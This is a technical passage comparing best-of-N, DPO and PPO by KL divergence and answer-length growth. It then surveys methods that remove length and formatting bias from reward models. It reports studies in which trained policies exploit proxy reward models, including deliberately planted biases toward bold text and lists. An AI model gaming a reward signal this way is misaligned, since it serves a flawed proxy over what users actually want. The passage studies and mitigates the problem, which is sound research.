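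Researchers therefore usually compare the methods by their KL divergence from the shared reference policy. Beirami and colleagues call it customary to plot reward or win rate against KL. A small divergence also suggests that the model has kept most of the reference policy's abilities.

### The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling

The BoN value follows from the reweighting factor. The KL divergence is the average of log(N · Q^(N−1)) over the selected answers. The best of N draws has an average log Q of −1/N, which gives

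KL = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 8 this is 2.08 − 0.875, or 1.20 nats. It rises to 3.17 nats at N = 64 and 5.91 at N = 1,000.

The formula is exact when scores are continuous and no single answer has a noticeable probability. Otherwise it is an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer. For best-of-8, that is 112 times a probability that is usually tiny for 200-token answers.

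The error can be large when answers are short. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, yes and no, and the reward model prefers yes. Best-of-8 returns yes 99.6% of the time, and its true KL divergence is 0.67 nats, not 1.20. However large N becomes, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing. For such prompts, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on the selected answer's reference probability, ε:

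KL ≈ (1 − q) · (log N + (N − 1) log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N) + q · log(q/ε)

Here q = 1 − (1 − ε)^N is the chance that at least one of N draws is that answer. In the yes-or-no example, the estimate is also 0.67 nats.

DPO has no such formula, so a developer has to estimate the divergence by averaging the log-ratio over answers sampled from the trained model. The log-ratio must cover the whole answer, because the BoN figure is also for a whole answer. Spread over 200 tokens, 1.20 nats is 0.006 nats per token. Kruzhilov's 0.54 nats per token would add up to 108 nats over an answer of that length, far more than any practical N could produce.

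### Length growth at equal KL

The KL-regularised solution gives a benchmark for how much length should grow at a given divergence. If score and length are jointly normal, as in the expected-maximum formula for BoN, each standard deviation of score adds ρσ tokens on average. Let z be an answer's score in standard deviations above the prompt's average. The solution multiplies the answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(tz), where t = s/β. Because z is standard normal, this shifts its mean from 0 to t and leaves its spread unchanged, so mean length rises by ρσt tokens.

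The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread, t standard deviations apart, is t²/2. Solving for t gives

expected rise in length = ρ · σ · √(2 · KL)

In the running example, ρσ is 0.3 × 80, or 24 tokens. At 1.20 nats, the ideal policy adds 24 × 1.55, or about 37 tokens, and best-of-8 adds 34. The table makes the same comparison for other values of N. Its last column sets ρ to 1, as if the policy ignored the reward and favoured long answers directly. Under the normal assumption, no policy can add more tokens than this column shows at the same divergence.

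| N | KL (nats) | Extra tokens, BoN | Extra tokens, ideal KL-regularised policy | Maximum for any policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 14 | 15 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 25 | 27 | 90 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 34 | 37 | 124 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 56 | 60 | 202 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 78 | 83 | 275 |

At equal KL, the average answer length of the two methods should differ by only a few tokens. DPO's ideal policy has a slightly higher average score than BoN because it gives extra weight to answers that score far above the rest. But BoN wins more comparisons by the reward model's own scores, with best-of-8 beating a single reference answer 89% of the time, compared with 86% for the ideal policy at the same KL.

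A DPO model that writes 100 more tokens than the reference policy may therefore have undergone much more optimisation. An increase of that size needs about 8.7 nats under the ideal policy, or roughly 40,000 samples per prompt under BoN. The other possibility is that the model has extrapolated, favouring length more strongly than the reward model's scores on reference answers would justify.

Measuring the KL divergence helps to separate these explanations. Dividing the rise in length by σ√(2 · KL) gives an effective correlation, which the developer can compare with the measured ρ. With 100 extra tokens at 8.7 nats, the effective correlation is 0.3, as expected. With 100 extra tokens at 3 nats, it is 0.51, so more optimisation alone can't explain the growth. (Long-tailed lengths can also raise the figure, because a policy then has very long answers to draw on.)

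Gui and colleagues compared the methods directly, using Pythia-2.8B with OpenAssistant's DeBERTa as the only reward model. They sampled eight answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst. They then trained DPO and IPO models on these pairs, and others on the original preference pairs, at several values of β. DPO and IPO could match the win rates of BoNBoN, which trains a model to imitate best-of-8 sampling, but only at settings that changed the output much more, in some cases nearly doubling average length.

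One theorem helps explain why DPO can overshoot best-of-8 even when it trains on the same samples. If a model reproduced best-of-8 exactly, the log-ratio of the best of the eight samples would exceed that of the worst by 18 nats on average. At β = 0.1, this is an implicit reward gap of 1.8. With hard labels, the DPO gradient would still have a weight of 0.14 on such a pair, so training would continue past the best-of-8 distribution.

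### How best-of-N and reinforcement learning use KL

The classic comparison across methods is Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, which used PPO because DPO didn't yet exist. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold model's score.

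With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two different curves:

- Best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)
- PPO: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Both curves rise and then fall, but log d grows more slowly than d, so the PPO curve turns down more gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the BoN formula using values of N up to 1,000, then successfully tested it on a run with N up to 60,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

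PPO needed a far larger KL divergence than BoN both to improve the gold score and to reduce it. The divergence grows roughly with log N in BoN, whereas in PPO without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of this growth is unrelated to the reward, because a policy can change its wording in ways that increase KL without changing either reward model's score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is not a suitable measure for comparing the amount of optimisation across methods.

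Their result makes the equal-KL benchmark less informative when DPO's answers are shorter than it predicts. Some of DPO's KL may come from changes unrelated to the score, which would make its answers shorter than predicted. Answers longer than the benchmark predicts are therefore stronger evidence of extrapolation.

Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the PPO curve to DPO and two related methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. This curve had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which is essentially Gao and colleagues' formula for BoN, fitted about as well as the PPO curve. The win rates therefore show that DPO over-optimises in a similar way, but not which of the two curves it follows.

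### A biased reward model under four methods

Zhang and colleagues deliberately biased reward models towards bold text and lists, then tested how strongly BoN, offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO exploited those biases. Because the biases were not towards length, the results apply to length only by analogy.

They started with UltraFeedback and removed every pair that contained the formatting being tested. To create a bias, they took answers with bold text or a list, paired each with a copy stripped of that formatting, and labelled the formatted version as preferred. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs per feature that differed only in formatting. An unbiased model would score the formatted version higher half the time.

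A small amount of biased training data was enough to make the reward model strongly prefer bold text or lists. The baseline model preferred bold text in 57.5% of pairs and lists in 51%. Adding 0.7% bold-text pairs to the training data raised the preference for bold text to 88%, and adding 1.4% list pairs raised the preference for lists to 79.5%. The later experiments used 1.4% added data to create a single bias and 2.1% to create both. The reward model with both biases preferred bold text in 83% of pairs and lists in 80%.

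The best-of-N (BoN) and offline DPO experiments both started from Llama-3-8B-it, which already used bold text and lists often. BoN made both features moderately more common as N grew. For offline DPO, Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, paired the best with the worst and trained with β = 0.1. Both features became more common with all four reward models, including the baseline. Zhang and colleagues did not match BoN and DPO by KL divergence, so these results can't rank the two methods at equal optimisation strength.

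The iterative DPO and PPO experiments used the doubly biased reward model and started from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold text. Zhang and colleagues divided 60,000 prompts into three sets. Offline DPO used all of them at once. Iterative DPO used one set per round, sampling new answers from the latest model and making that model the new reference policy. This kept the number of reward-model queries equal between the two DPO variants.

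| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO, 60,000 prompts | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds of 20,000 | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

After one round on 20,000 pairs, iterative DPO had about as much formatting bias as offline DPO had after 60,000, and almost the same win rate (20.7%). Extra pairs from the original model added little bias, while the same number from the updated models in the next two rounds added a lot. The number of training pairs is therefore a poor measure of optimisation strength, as is β when the reference policy changes every round.

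BoN would have struggled to produce the same change from the SFT model. Only 0.37% of the SFT model's answers contain bold text, so best-of-8 can raise the share to at most 2.9% and best-of-64 to at most 21%, even if the reward model always scores bold text highest. Matching iterative DPO's 26.9% would take at least 85 samples per prompt. These limits are rough because the 0.37% comes from just three answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

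Some of the change was real improvement rather than exploitation. Iterative DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 76.9% to 80.5%, although PPO lowered it to 73.6%. The win rates are harder to interpret because GPT-4 Turbo preferred bold text in 89.5% of the formatting test pairs and lists in 76%, and length control doesn't adjust for either.

The analogy with length is closest for repeated training, because answer length also grew much more over several rounds than in one in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. The analogy is weaker for the size of the effect. A model can add bold text to any answer without changing a word, but a longer answer needs more content or more repetition, which a reward model may score lower. Lists can also make answers longer, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure that.

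### Where KL misleads

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction. Under iterative DPO, the share of answers with bold text rose from 0.37% to 26.9%. A policy that changed only this share could make the same shift with a KL divergence of 0.93 nats. Best-of-8 has a larger KL divergence, 1.20 nats, but can raise the share to at most 2.9%.

The weak correlation between KL and length among Park and colleagues' DPO models comes partly from their experimental design. They trained nine models on each dataset, combining three values of β with three strengths of length penalty, one of which was zero. Six of the nine models were therefore penalised for length but could still change in other ways. In the formula, the penalty lowers ρ, so length can stay flat while KL rises.

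The KL estimate for DPO can also be unreliable. The BoN formula needs no sampling, but the DPO figure is an average over a limited number of answers, each with a log-ratio summed over many tokens. Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length between models that the estimated KL did not reflect. A training method that penalises estimated KL can also exploit errors in the estimate, but BoN can't because it never optimises against the estimate.

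Developers should also check the direction of the divergence. The usual value is an average over the optimised policy's answers. Averaging over the reference policy's answers gives (N − 1) − log N for BoN, or 4.92 nats at N = 8. Rafailov and colleagues plotted DPO win rates against both versions, and divergence values from the two plots aren't comparable.

Matching the methods by average reward score avoids some of these problems. Gao and colleagues found that BoN and PPO looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, although PPO started with a larger gap between the two scores and eventually reached a higher gold score. In the jointly normal example, each standard deviation of extra score adds 24 tokens under both BoN and the ideal policy. If a DPO model matched the average score of best-of-8 but added 60 tokens instead of 34, the link between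 score and length in the reference answers would not explain the extra 26.

This comparison relies on the reward model scoring the DPO model's new answers sensibly. If its scores flatten for long answers, as Zhao and colleagues found with theirs, a DPO model can keep adding length without raising its score. Matching by score would show the extra length but understate how far the model had moved. A developer comparing the two methods should therefore sweep N and β and record length, average score and KL for every run.

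## Correcting the length preference in the reward model

BoN and DPO with hard labels respond to a correction only if it changes which answer scores higher. Suppose a reward model gives a 300-token answer 2.0 and a 150-token answer to the same prompt 1.7. The simplest correction is a fixed length penalty, which subtracts α points for every token:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · len(y)

The long answer loses 150α more to the penalty than the short one does, so its 0.3-point lead disappears when α reaches 0.002. Below that value, BoN still returns the long answer and DPO still treats it as preferred. Both switch to the short answer once α exceeds 0.002.

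| Penalty per token | Long answer | Short answer | BoN choice and hard DPO label | Soft label for the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.70 | Long | 57% |
| 0.001 | 1.70 | 1.55 | Long | 54% |
| 0.003 | 1.10 | 1.25 | Short | 46% |

Any change in the length penalty changes both soft labels and the result of reinforcement learning. At β = 0.1, the KL-regularised solution multiplies the odds of the long answer over the short one by 20 without a penalty and by 4.5 with a penalty of 0.001. Much of the evidence on corrections comes from PPO, where even a small correction has some effect, but the same correction could leave most BoN choices and DPO labels unchanged.

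### How large a penalty should be

Leads differ from prompt to prompt, so raising the penalty reverses a few more choices at a time. If score and length are jointly normal, as in the formula for BoN, the average length growth reaches zero at

α = ρ · s / σ

The slope of a straight line fitted to score against length is ρs/σ, where ρ is the within-prompt correlation between score and length, and s and σ are the standard deviations of score and length among answers to one prompt. In the running example, ρ is 0.3 and σ is 80 tokens. If s is one point, the slope is 0.00375 points per token.

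| Penalty per token | Within-prompt correlation after the penalty | Extra tokens, best-of-8 | Length gap in DPO pairs, best and worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 34 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 26 | 42 |
| 0.002 | 0.15 | 17 | 27 |
| 0.00375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | −0.10 | −12 | −19 |

One penalty suits both methods here because both use samples from the same reference policy. Off-policy pairs need their own slope.

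A length penalty takes almost no compute, but its size has to be proportional to the spread of the reward model's scores. Singhal and colleagues therefore scaled theirs by the standard deviation of the reward. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, instead tuned a constant by hand, because the relationship between reward and length keeps shifting as reinforcement learning changes the policy. In BoN the policy doesn't change, so this relationship only has to be measured once.

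A single length penalty for all reward models works badly. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, subtracted 0.001 points per character (roughly 0.004 per token). They used reward models as judges and measured how much win rates varied when the same language models wrote concisely, normally or verbosely. The penalty left this variation unchanged at 37.8% for one reward model, Eurus-RM-7b.

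The same penalty was far too strong for another reward model, the two-billion-parameter GRM. When Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to label DPO pairs, the longer answer was preferred in 55% of pairs without the penalty and 26% with it. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the labels made with the penalty shortened its average answer from 1,968 characters to 1,571.

### Separating length from quality during training

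A developer who can retrain the reward model can try to keep length out of the score altogether. ODIN, the method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues propose, puts two final layers, or "heads", on the same network. One head outputs a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training combines three losses:

- The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum r_Q + r_L, so the two scores together have to predict the recorded preferences.
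- The length loss, |corr(r_Q, len)| − corr(r_L, len), pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one.
- The orthogonality loss, |W_Q · W_L|, pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards a right angle, so that they rely on different features.

After training, the developer discards the length head and uses r_Q alone. Scoring an answer then costs no more than before.

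Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on about 22,000 pairs of OpenAssistant answers. ODIN cut the correlation between score and length from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one.

Given these accuracies, and since people preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, the uncorrected reward model must have preferred it in about 78% of pairs, and ODIN in about 73% (0.66 × 0.824 + 0.34 × 0.546). ODIN therefore removed almost all of the correlation with length, but less than half of the excess preference for longer answers over people's rate. This is probably because the length loss uses a correlation computed over a batch of answers to different prompts, so it doesn't directly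 control comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

A correlation of zero also leaves room for a curved relationship, such as a score that peaks at medium length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, impose a stricter condition, that scores should have the same distribution at every length. They sort answers into M bins by length and add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

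λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′), summed over all pairs of bins

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between two whole distributions, not only between their averages. The setting λ controls how strongly training penalises that difference.

Ideally, a reward model would give an answer the same score if only its length had been different. Pairs of answers that differ only in length are hard to produce, so Wang and colleagues' causal regularisation instead enforces statistical independence between scores and length, a condition any such model would meet. Meeting this condition doesn't prove that the model ignores length, and it also stops the scores from reflecting any real link between length and quality. A "conditional" version compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected with rejected. This lets longer answers score higher on average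 if people preferred them more often.

In a test close to BoN, they sampled 50 answers per prompt, ranked them by score and averaged the lengths at each rank. With a larger λ, shorter answers moved towards the top, where best-of-50 would select them. They also trained Llama-3 8B policies with PPO, and both versions achieved better win scores at a given length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

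### What a straight line does to long answers

A fixed penalty assumes that every extra token adds the same amount of reward. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption by letting a small neural network learn the shape of the bias. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. **Warm-up.** They train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and deliberately leave its length bias in place.
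2. **Fitting.** They hold the reward model fixed and train the small network to predict its scores from answer length alone. The network first turns the length into 32 numbers, much as language models encode a token's position. Its training maximises the correlation between predicted and actual scores.
3. **Debiasing.** They train the reward model further, adding the absolute correlation between its scores and the network's predictions to the Bradley–Terry loss. The two models take turns every eight steps, so the network can keep tracking whatever bias remains.

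This network produced the curve mentioned earlier, which is nearly linear up to about 100 tokens and then flattens. In some cases, the curve also dipped slightly for longer answers.

Suppose length alone adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. The table shows how much of this undue reward is left after two different penalties.

| Answer length | Reward from length alone | After a penalty of 0.01 per token | After a penalty of 0.003 per token |
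|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 100 tokens | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 200 tokens | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.40 |
| 300 tokens | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.10 |

The larger penalty fits the short answers perfectly, but a 300-token answer then has to be two points better than a 100-token one to win. The smaller penalty is a compromise that corrects short answers too little and long ones too much. It gives 100-token answers an advantage over both shorter and longer ones, so BoN would tend to select answers near that length. In a DPO pair with 200 and 300 tokens, the shorter answer would win unless the longer one was at least 0.3 points better. If the true curve dips, the penalty subtracts a bonus that long answers never received.

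FiMi-RM avoids this problem, and its corrected reward models led to shorter output than uncorrected ones under both BoN and DPO. But the exact shape of the fitted curve may not apply elsewhere, because Zhao and colleagues used Anthropic's dialogues, where answers average about 80 tokens, leaving fewer long answers to fit. The rise in reward up to 100 tokens may also be partly justified, since very short answers often leave something out.

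### Calibrating scores without retraining

Huang and colleagues also fit a curve, but they leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores afterwards. They treat each score as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(len(y))

One correction method estimates the length bias as the typical score of answers with a similar length. This assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length on average, that the data contain enough answers at every length, and that the bias changes gradually with length.

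The curve comes from LOWESS, a standard form of local regression. For each answer, LOWESS takes the one-third of the dataset closest to it in length and gives an answer at distance d the weight (1 − (d/d_max)³)³, where d_max is the largest distance in that group. The weight is 0.67 at half of d_max and zero at d_max. LOWESS then fits a weighted straight line and uses it to predict the score at the answer's own length. It repeats the fit three times, giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from the curve. The calibrated score is the original score minus the prediction.

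Suppose that in the opening example, answers of around 300 tokens typically score 1.6 and answers of around 150 tokens typically score 1.1. The calibrated scores are then 0.4 for the long answer and 0.6 for the short one, which reverses both the BoN choice and the DPO label. If the curve is nearly flat, with a typical score of 1.5 at 150 tokens, the short answer's calibrated score is only 0.2 and the long answer still scores higher.

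Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. The method suits DPO because the developer already has a large set of scored answers. For BoN, the eight or so candidates for a single request are too few to fit a curve, so the developer would have to fit one beforehand on stored answers and look up its prediction for the length of each new answer.

The curve is fitted to answers pooled across prompts. If difficult prompts get both longer answers and lower scores, the curve will be too flat and the correction too weak. Lamparth and colleagues found in 2026 that a published correction can pass a pooled test but fail a within-prompt one, so pooled results can be misleading. With several answers to each prompt, a developer could subtract the prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve.

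Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models using RewardBench. Calibration raised average accuracy by about three points, but the benchmark favours short answers. Always choosing the shorter answer gets 60% of RewardBench right, and 90% of its "Chat Hard" section. The gain was largest when they subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bias, which overcorrects for length. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a new preference for short answers.

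### DPO with calibrated scores

The DPO experiments are better evidence. Huang and colleagues took five sampled answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, scored them with one of two reward models, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on these pairs. The GRM model used here had eight billion parameters. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, followed by the average answer length in characters.

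| Language model and reward model | Before DPO | Uncorrected scores | Length penalty | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | 23.9%, 1,967 | 41.8%, 2,404 | 50.0%, 1,989 | 51.4%, 1,867 |
| Llama, GRM | 23.9%, 1,967 | 41.0%, 2,438 | 48.4%, 1,996 | 50.5%, 1,858 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 47.0%, 1,521 | 62.8%, 2,365 | 67.5%, 1,491 | 69.5%, 1,798 |
| Gemma, GRM | 47.0%, 1,521 | 63.2%, 2,106 | 66.3%, 1,426 | 70.5%, 1,780 |

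Local regression raised the win rate by 7 to 10 points over uncorrected scores and removed more than half of the length growth in every case. The length penalty achieved most of the same improvement, with win rates 1 to 4 points lower. Both corrections also reduced the drop in performance on other benchmarks that DPO caused. Gemma's average on eight of them, including maths and general knowledge, fell from 63.7 to 55.3 after DPO with uncorrected GRM scores, but only to 58.3 with calibrated ones.

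A developer can also subtract only part of the estimated bias. For Llama with FsfairX, subtracting 40% gave an average length of 2,340 characters and a win rate of 46.4%. Subtracting 80% gave 2,028 characters and 50.3%. Each label either flips or stays the same, but across 60,000 prompts the combined effect changes fairly smoothly as more of the bias is subtracted.

Shinoda and colleagues repeated the FsfairX experiments in 2026 and found smaller gains. Local regression raised the length-controlled win rate by about five points for both language models, but the raw win rate fell by 2.7 points for Llama and 7.2 for Gemma. Shorter answers lose some raw wins because the judge favours longer ones, so this drop doesn't prove that quality fell.

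Another of their results suggests the correction can overshoot. On RM-Bench, calibration raised FsfairX's accuracy from 50% to 80% when the better answer had the plainer style, but lowered it from 88% to 60% when the better answer had the more elaborate style.

### Comparing corrections along a curve

A single win rate isn't enough to tell which of two corrections is better when their answers differ in length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues instead trained many policies with different settings and plotted each policy's quality score against its average answer length. The score is 50 plus the percentage of wins against the SFT model minus the percentage of losses, so 40% wins and 30% losses give 60. For each correction, the best scores at each length form a curve, and a better correction has a higher curve.

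They drew these curves for PPO and for ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning method. ODIN's curve was above the ordinary reward model's wherever answers averaged at least 210 tokens, close to the SFT model's average of 220, even though the ordinary reward model had the advantage of length penalties, limits on extreme rewards and a larger search over settings. Eight students also compared answers from policies matched for average length, without knowing which policy had written which answer. They preferred ODIN's policies to ones trained with a length penalty, most clearly at the greatest length, 260 tokens.

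The same approach would work for BoN by varying N and for DPO by varying β. Its main drawback is the number of training runs it requires. The curve includes only the best run at each length, so every method needs a similar number of runs.

### Keeping the length that readers want

The main objection to all of these corrections is that they treat length the same way for every prompt. A reader may want 300 tokens for a detailed explanation but find 150 too many for a simple fact. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that people often prefer more detail and sometimes ask for it. Huang and colleagues point out that their own assumption fails if the prompts ask for a particular length.

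Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, respond with a correction that depends on the prompt. Their method, ALBM, starts with a quality head and a length head, as in ODIN, but keeps the length score. A third head reads the prompt and outputs a weight w(x):

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y)

All answers to a prompt share the same weight, so BoN and DPO would in effect use a different length preference for each prompt. In the opening example, this could act like a penalty of 0.001 if the prompt asked for an explanation, and the 300-token answer would win. For a factual question, it could act like a penalty of 0.003, and the 150-token answer would win. ALBM assumes that the length readers want can be predicted from the prompt. It requires retraining but adds only 0.75% to the time needed to score an answer.

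Bu and colleagues trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT and compared ALBM with ODIN and with a training set balanced by length.

| Method | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Average tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | 206 |
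| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 228 |

The SFT model's answers averaged 198 tokens, so ALBM removed about half of the length growth. It was also the only correction that didn't reduce accuracy. If people prefer the longer answer in 56% of pairs, as Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT, ALBM is closest to that rate at 59%, compared with about 73% for the uncorrected model and 48% for ODIN.

GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy's answers to the uncorrected policy's in 37% of comparisons and preferred the uncorrected policy's in 28%, with the rest tied. ODIN's policy won 28% of its comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%. ALBM's answers were shorter than the uncorrected policy's, so a judge's preference for length can't explain why ALBM won, though it could explain part of ALBM's advantage over ODIN.

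The results don't fully establish that the weights follow what readers want. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if people preferred the longer answer, whatever the prompt asked for, but people may have preferred that answer because it was better. Their more direct test used questions from four online forums, on topics from baking to law. They measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed when they lengthened one answer and shortened the other. ALBM's reliance on length followed the human pattern across forums more closely than ODIN's did.

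ALBM also didn't improve accuracy with every base model. Accuracy fell from 64.5% to 63.3% with Llama-3-8B and from 63.3% to 62.9% with Vicuna-13B, though in both cases it was still higher than with ODIN or balanced data. The downstream tests all used PPO, so ALBM's effect on BoN choices and DPO labels is untested.

### Changing activations or training data

Methods published in 2026 target the reward model's internal activity or its training pairs. The first group includes the linear probe that Fein and colleagues tested on maths answers and CIRM, in which Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons. Shinoda and colleagues run 500 RewardBench examples through the reward model and find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with answer length, positively or negatively. When scoring new answers, they replace each of these neurons' activity with its median value. They do the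 same for four other features, including bold text and exclamation marks.

CIRM needs no retraining, but the developer has to choose how many neurons to edit for each feature. Shinoda and colleagues tried 100 of the 16,807 possible combinations. The best one edited 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX.

CIRM hardly changed FsfairX's preference for length. The longer answer was preferred in 63% of DPO pairs both before and after the correction, and the trained Llama model's answers shortened only from 2,368 to 2,345 characters. The length-controlled win rate still rose from 37.8% to 39.5%, and the raw win rate also rose, so CIRM may have improved the labels in other ways.

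In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) change the training data instead. They start with pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, A, to the shorter one, B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A at B's length without changing its meaning. If a reference reward model then prefers B, they treat its original preference for A as length bias and add a training pair in which B beats the rewritten A. They also add pairs of equally long answers in which one has worse content.

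This method requires a lot of data. Kim and colleagues generated about 945,000 rewritten pairs from 50,000 original ones and kept 412,000 for training. The method also assumes that rewriting can change length without changing content, which Reber and colleagues found difficult when measuring bias. Finally, it depends on the reference reward model judging content correctly once lengths match.

They retrained a three-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Its accuracy on these pairs rose from 25% to 49%, which removes a strong bias but is no better than guessing. Its accuracy on RewardBench was also only about 50%. Even so, PPO with the retrained model cut average answer length from 2,048 to 1,118 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 19% to 37%. PPO with ODIN, rebuilt on the same base model, gave answers of similar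 length but a win rate of only 12%.

Patterning, a method that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, apply to reward models, keeps the original pairs but changes how much each one counts. They first train a reward model and sample many slightly different versions of its weights. For each training pair, they then calculate

susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

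The covariance is taken over the sampled versions. A negative susceptibility means giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers choose a target, such as better results when the worse answer has the more elaborate style. They then solve for the weights that should produce it and retrain the reward model from scratch.

They tested this on Gemma 2 9B with RM-Bench.

| RM-Bench accuracy | Original weights | New weights |
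|---|---|---|
| Better answer has the more elaborate style | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Worse answer has the more elaborate style | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The gain in the last row almost exactly matches the loss in the first, and accuracy at equal style barely changed. The reward model relied less on style but didn't become better at judging content. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent check because the researchers had defined their target on RM-Bench. They also report that SteerRM, which edits activations without retraining, raised another reward model's accuracy by 10.3 points when the worse answer had the more elaborate style and lowered it by 5.5 when the better one did.

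Patterning takes more work than a length penalty, but a developer can inspect the weights. When accuracy on safety questions fell, Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing those pairs. The weights also transferred without recalculation to Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly to Llama 3.1 8B.

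## Correcting length in the DPO data and loss

A corrected reward model affects DPO only through the labels. Even if the labels contain no preference for length, the trained model can write longer answers, because the DPO loss sums over tokens and puts few limits on answers longer than those in the pairs. Tsymboi and colleagues, for example, rebalanced the pairs towards shorter chosen answers, but this barely shortened the output. Developers therefore also correct the pairs and the loss.

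### Balancing the pairs

The simplest data correction is to resample the pairs until the longer answer is chosen in half of them. Suppose it is chosen in 39,000 of 60,000 pairs. The developer keeps the other 21,000 pairs and a random 21,000 of the 39,000, which discards 30% of the data.

Zhang and colleagues used a softer version to train the small reward models that selected their DPO pairs. If the chosen answer is at least as long as the rejected one in a share f₊ of the pairs and shorter in a share f₋, they sample the first group with weight

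exp(f₊/τ) / (exp(f₊/τ) + exp(f₋/τ))

If the two groups' shares are 65% and 35%, setting τ to 1 lowers the larger share to 57%, and higher values of τ bring it closer to 50%. They also subtracted ρ points per token of length difference in the reward models' loss, then subtracted the same amount again when estimating score gaps. As printed, these two steps can cancel out, because a reward model can offset the first by scoring answers ρ points higher per token, and the second then removes that bonus. The balanced sampling may account for most of the benefit they found.

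Balancing by count ignores the size of the length gaps and discards some pairs in which the longer answer was better. It also raises the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter. When Lu and colleagues trained only on such pairs, DPO learned badly.

Another approach is to subtract a length penalty from the score before labelling. Chen and colleagues do this in DICE, their method for training a DPO model further on its own implicit reward, with a fixed penalty of α points per character. They choose the α that brings the average length gap between chosen and rejected answers closest to zero. Testing a value only requires relabelling stored answers, not training a model, so a simple random search is enough. For Zephyr-7B, the search gave α = 0.023, which moved the gap from 1,031 characters to −21.

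They then trained on the pairs from three values of α. Zephyr's length-controlled win rate before this training was 12.7%.

| α | Average output (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,570 | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| 0.023 (balanced) | 2,109 | 18.9% | 19.3% |
| 0.046 | 876 | 14.4% | 9.1% |

Almost all of the improvement depended on the correction. The size of the penalty also mattered, since doubling α cut the output length by more than half and lost most of the gain. Replacing half of the balanced pairs with existing UltraFeedback pairs shortened the output further, to 1,848 characters, at about the same length-controlled win rate (19.0%). The average gap in the labels therefore doesn't determine the output length on its own.

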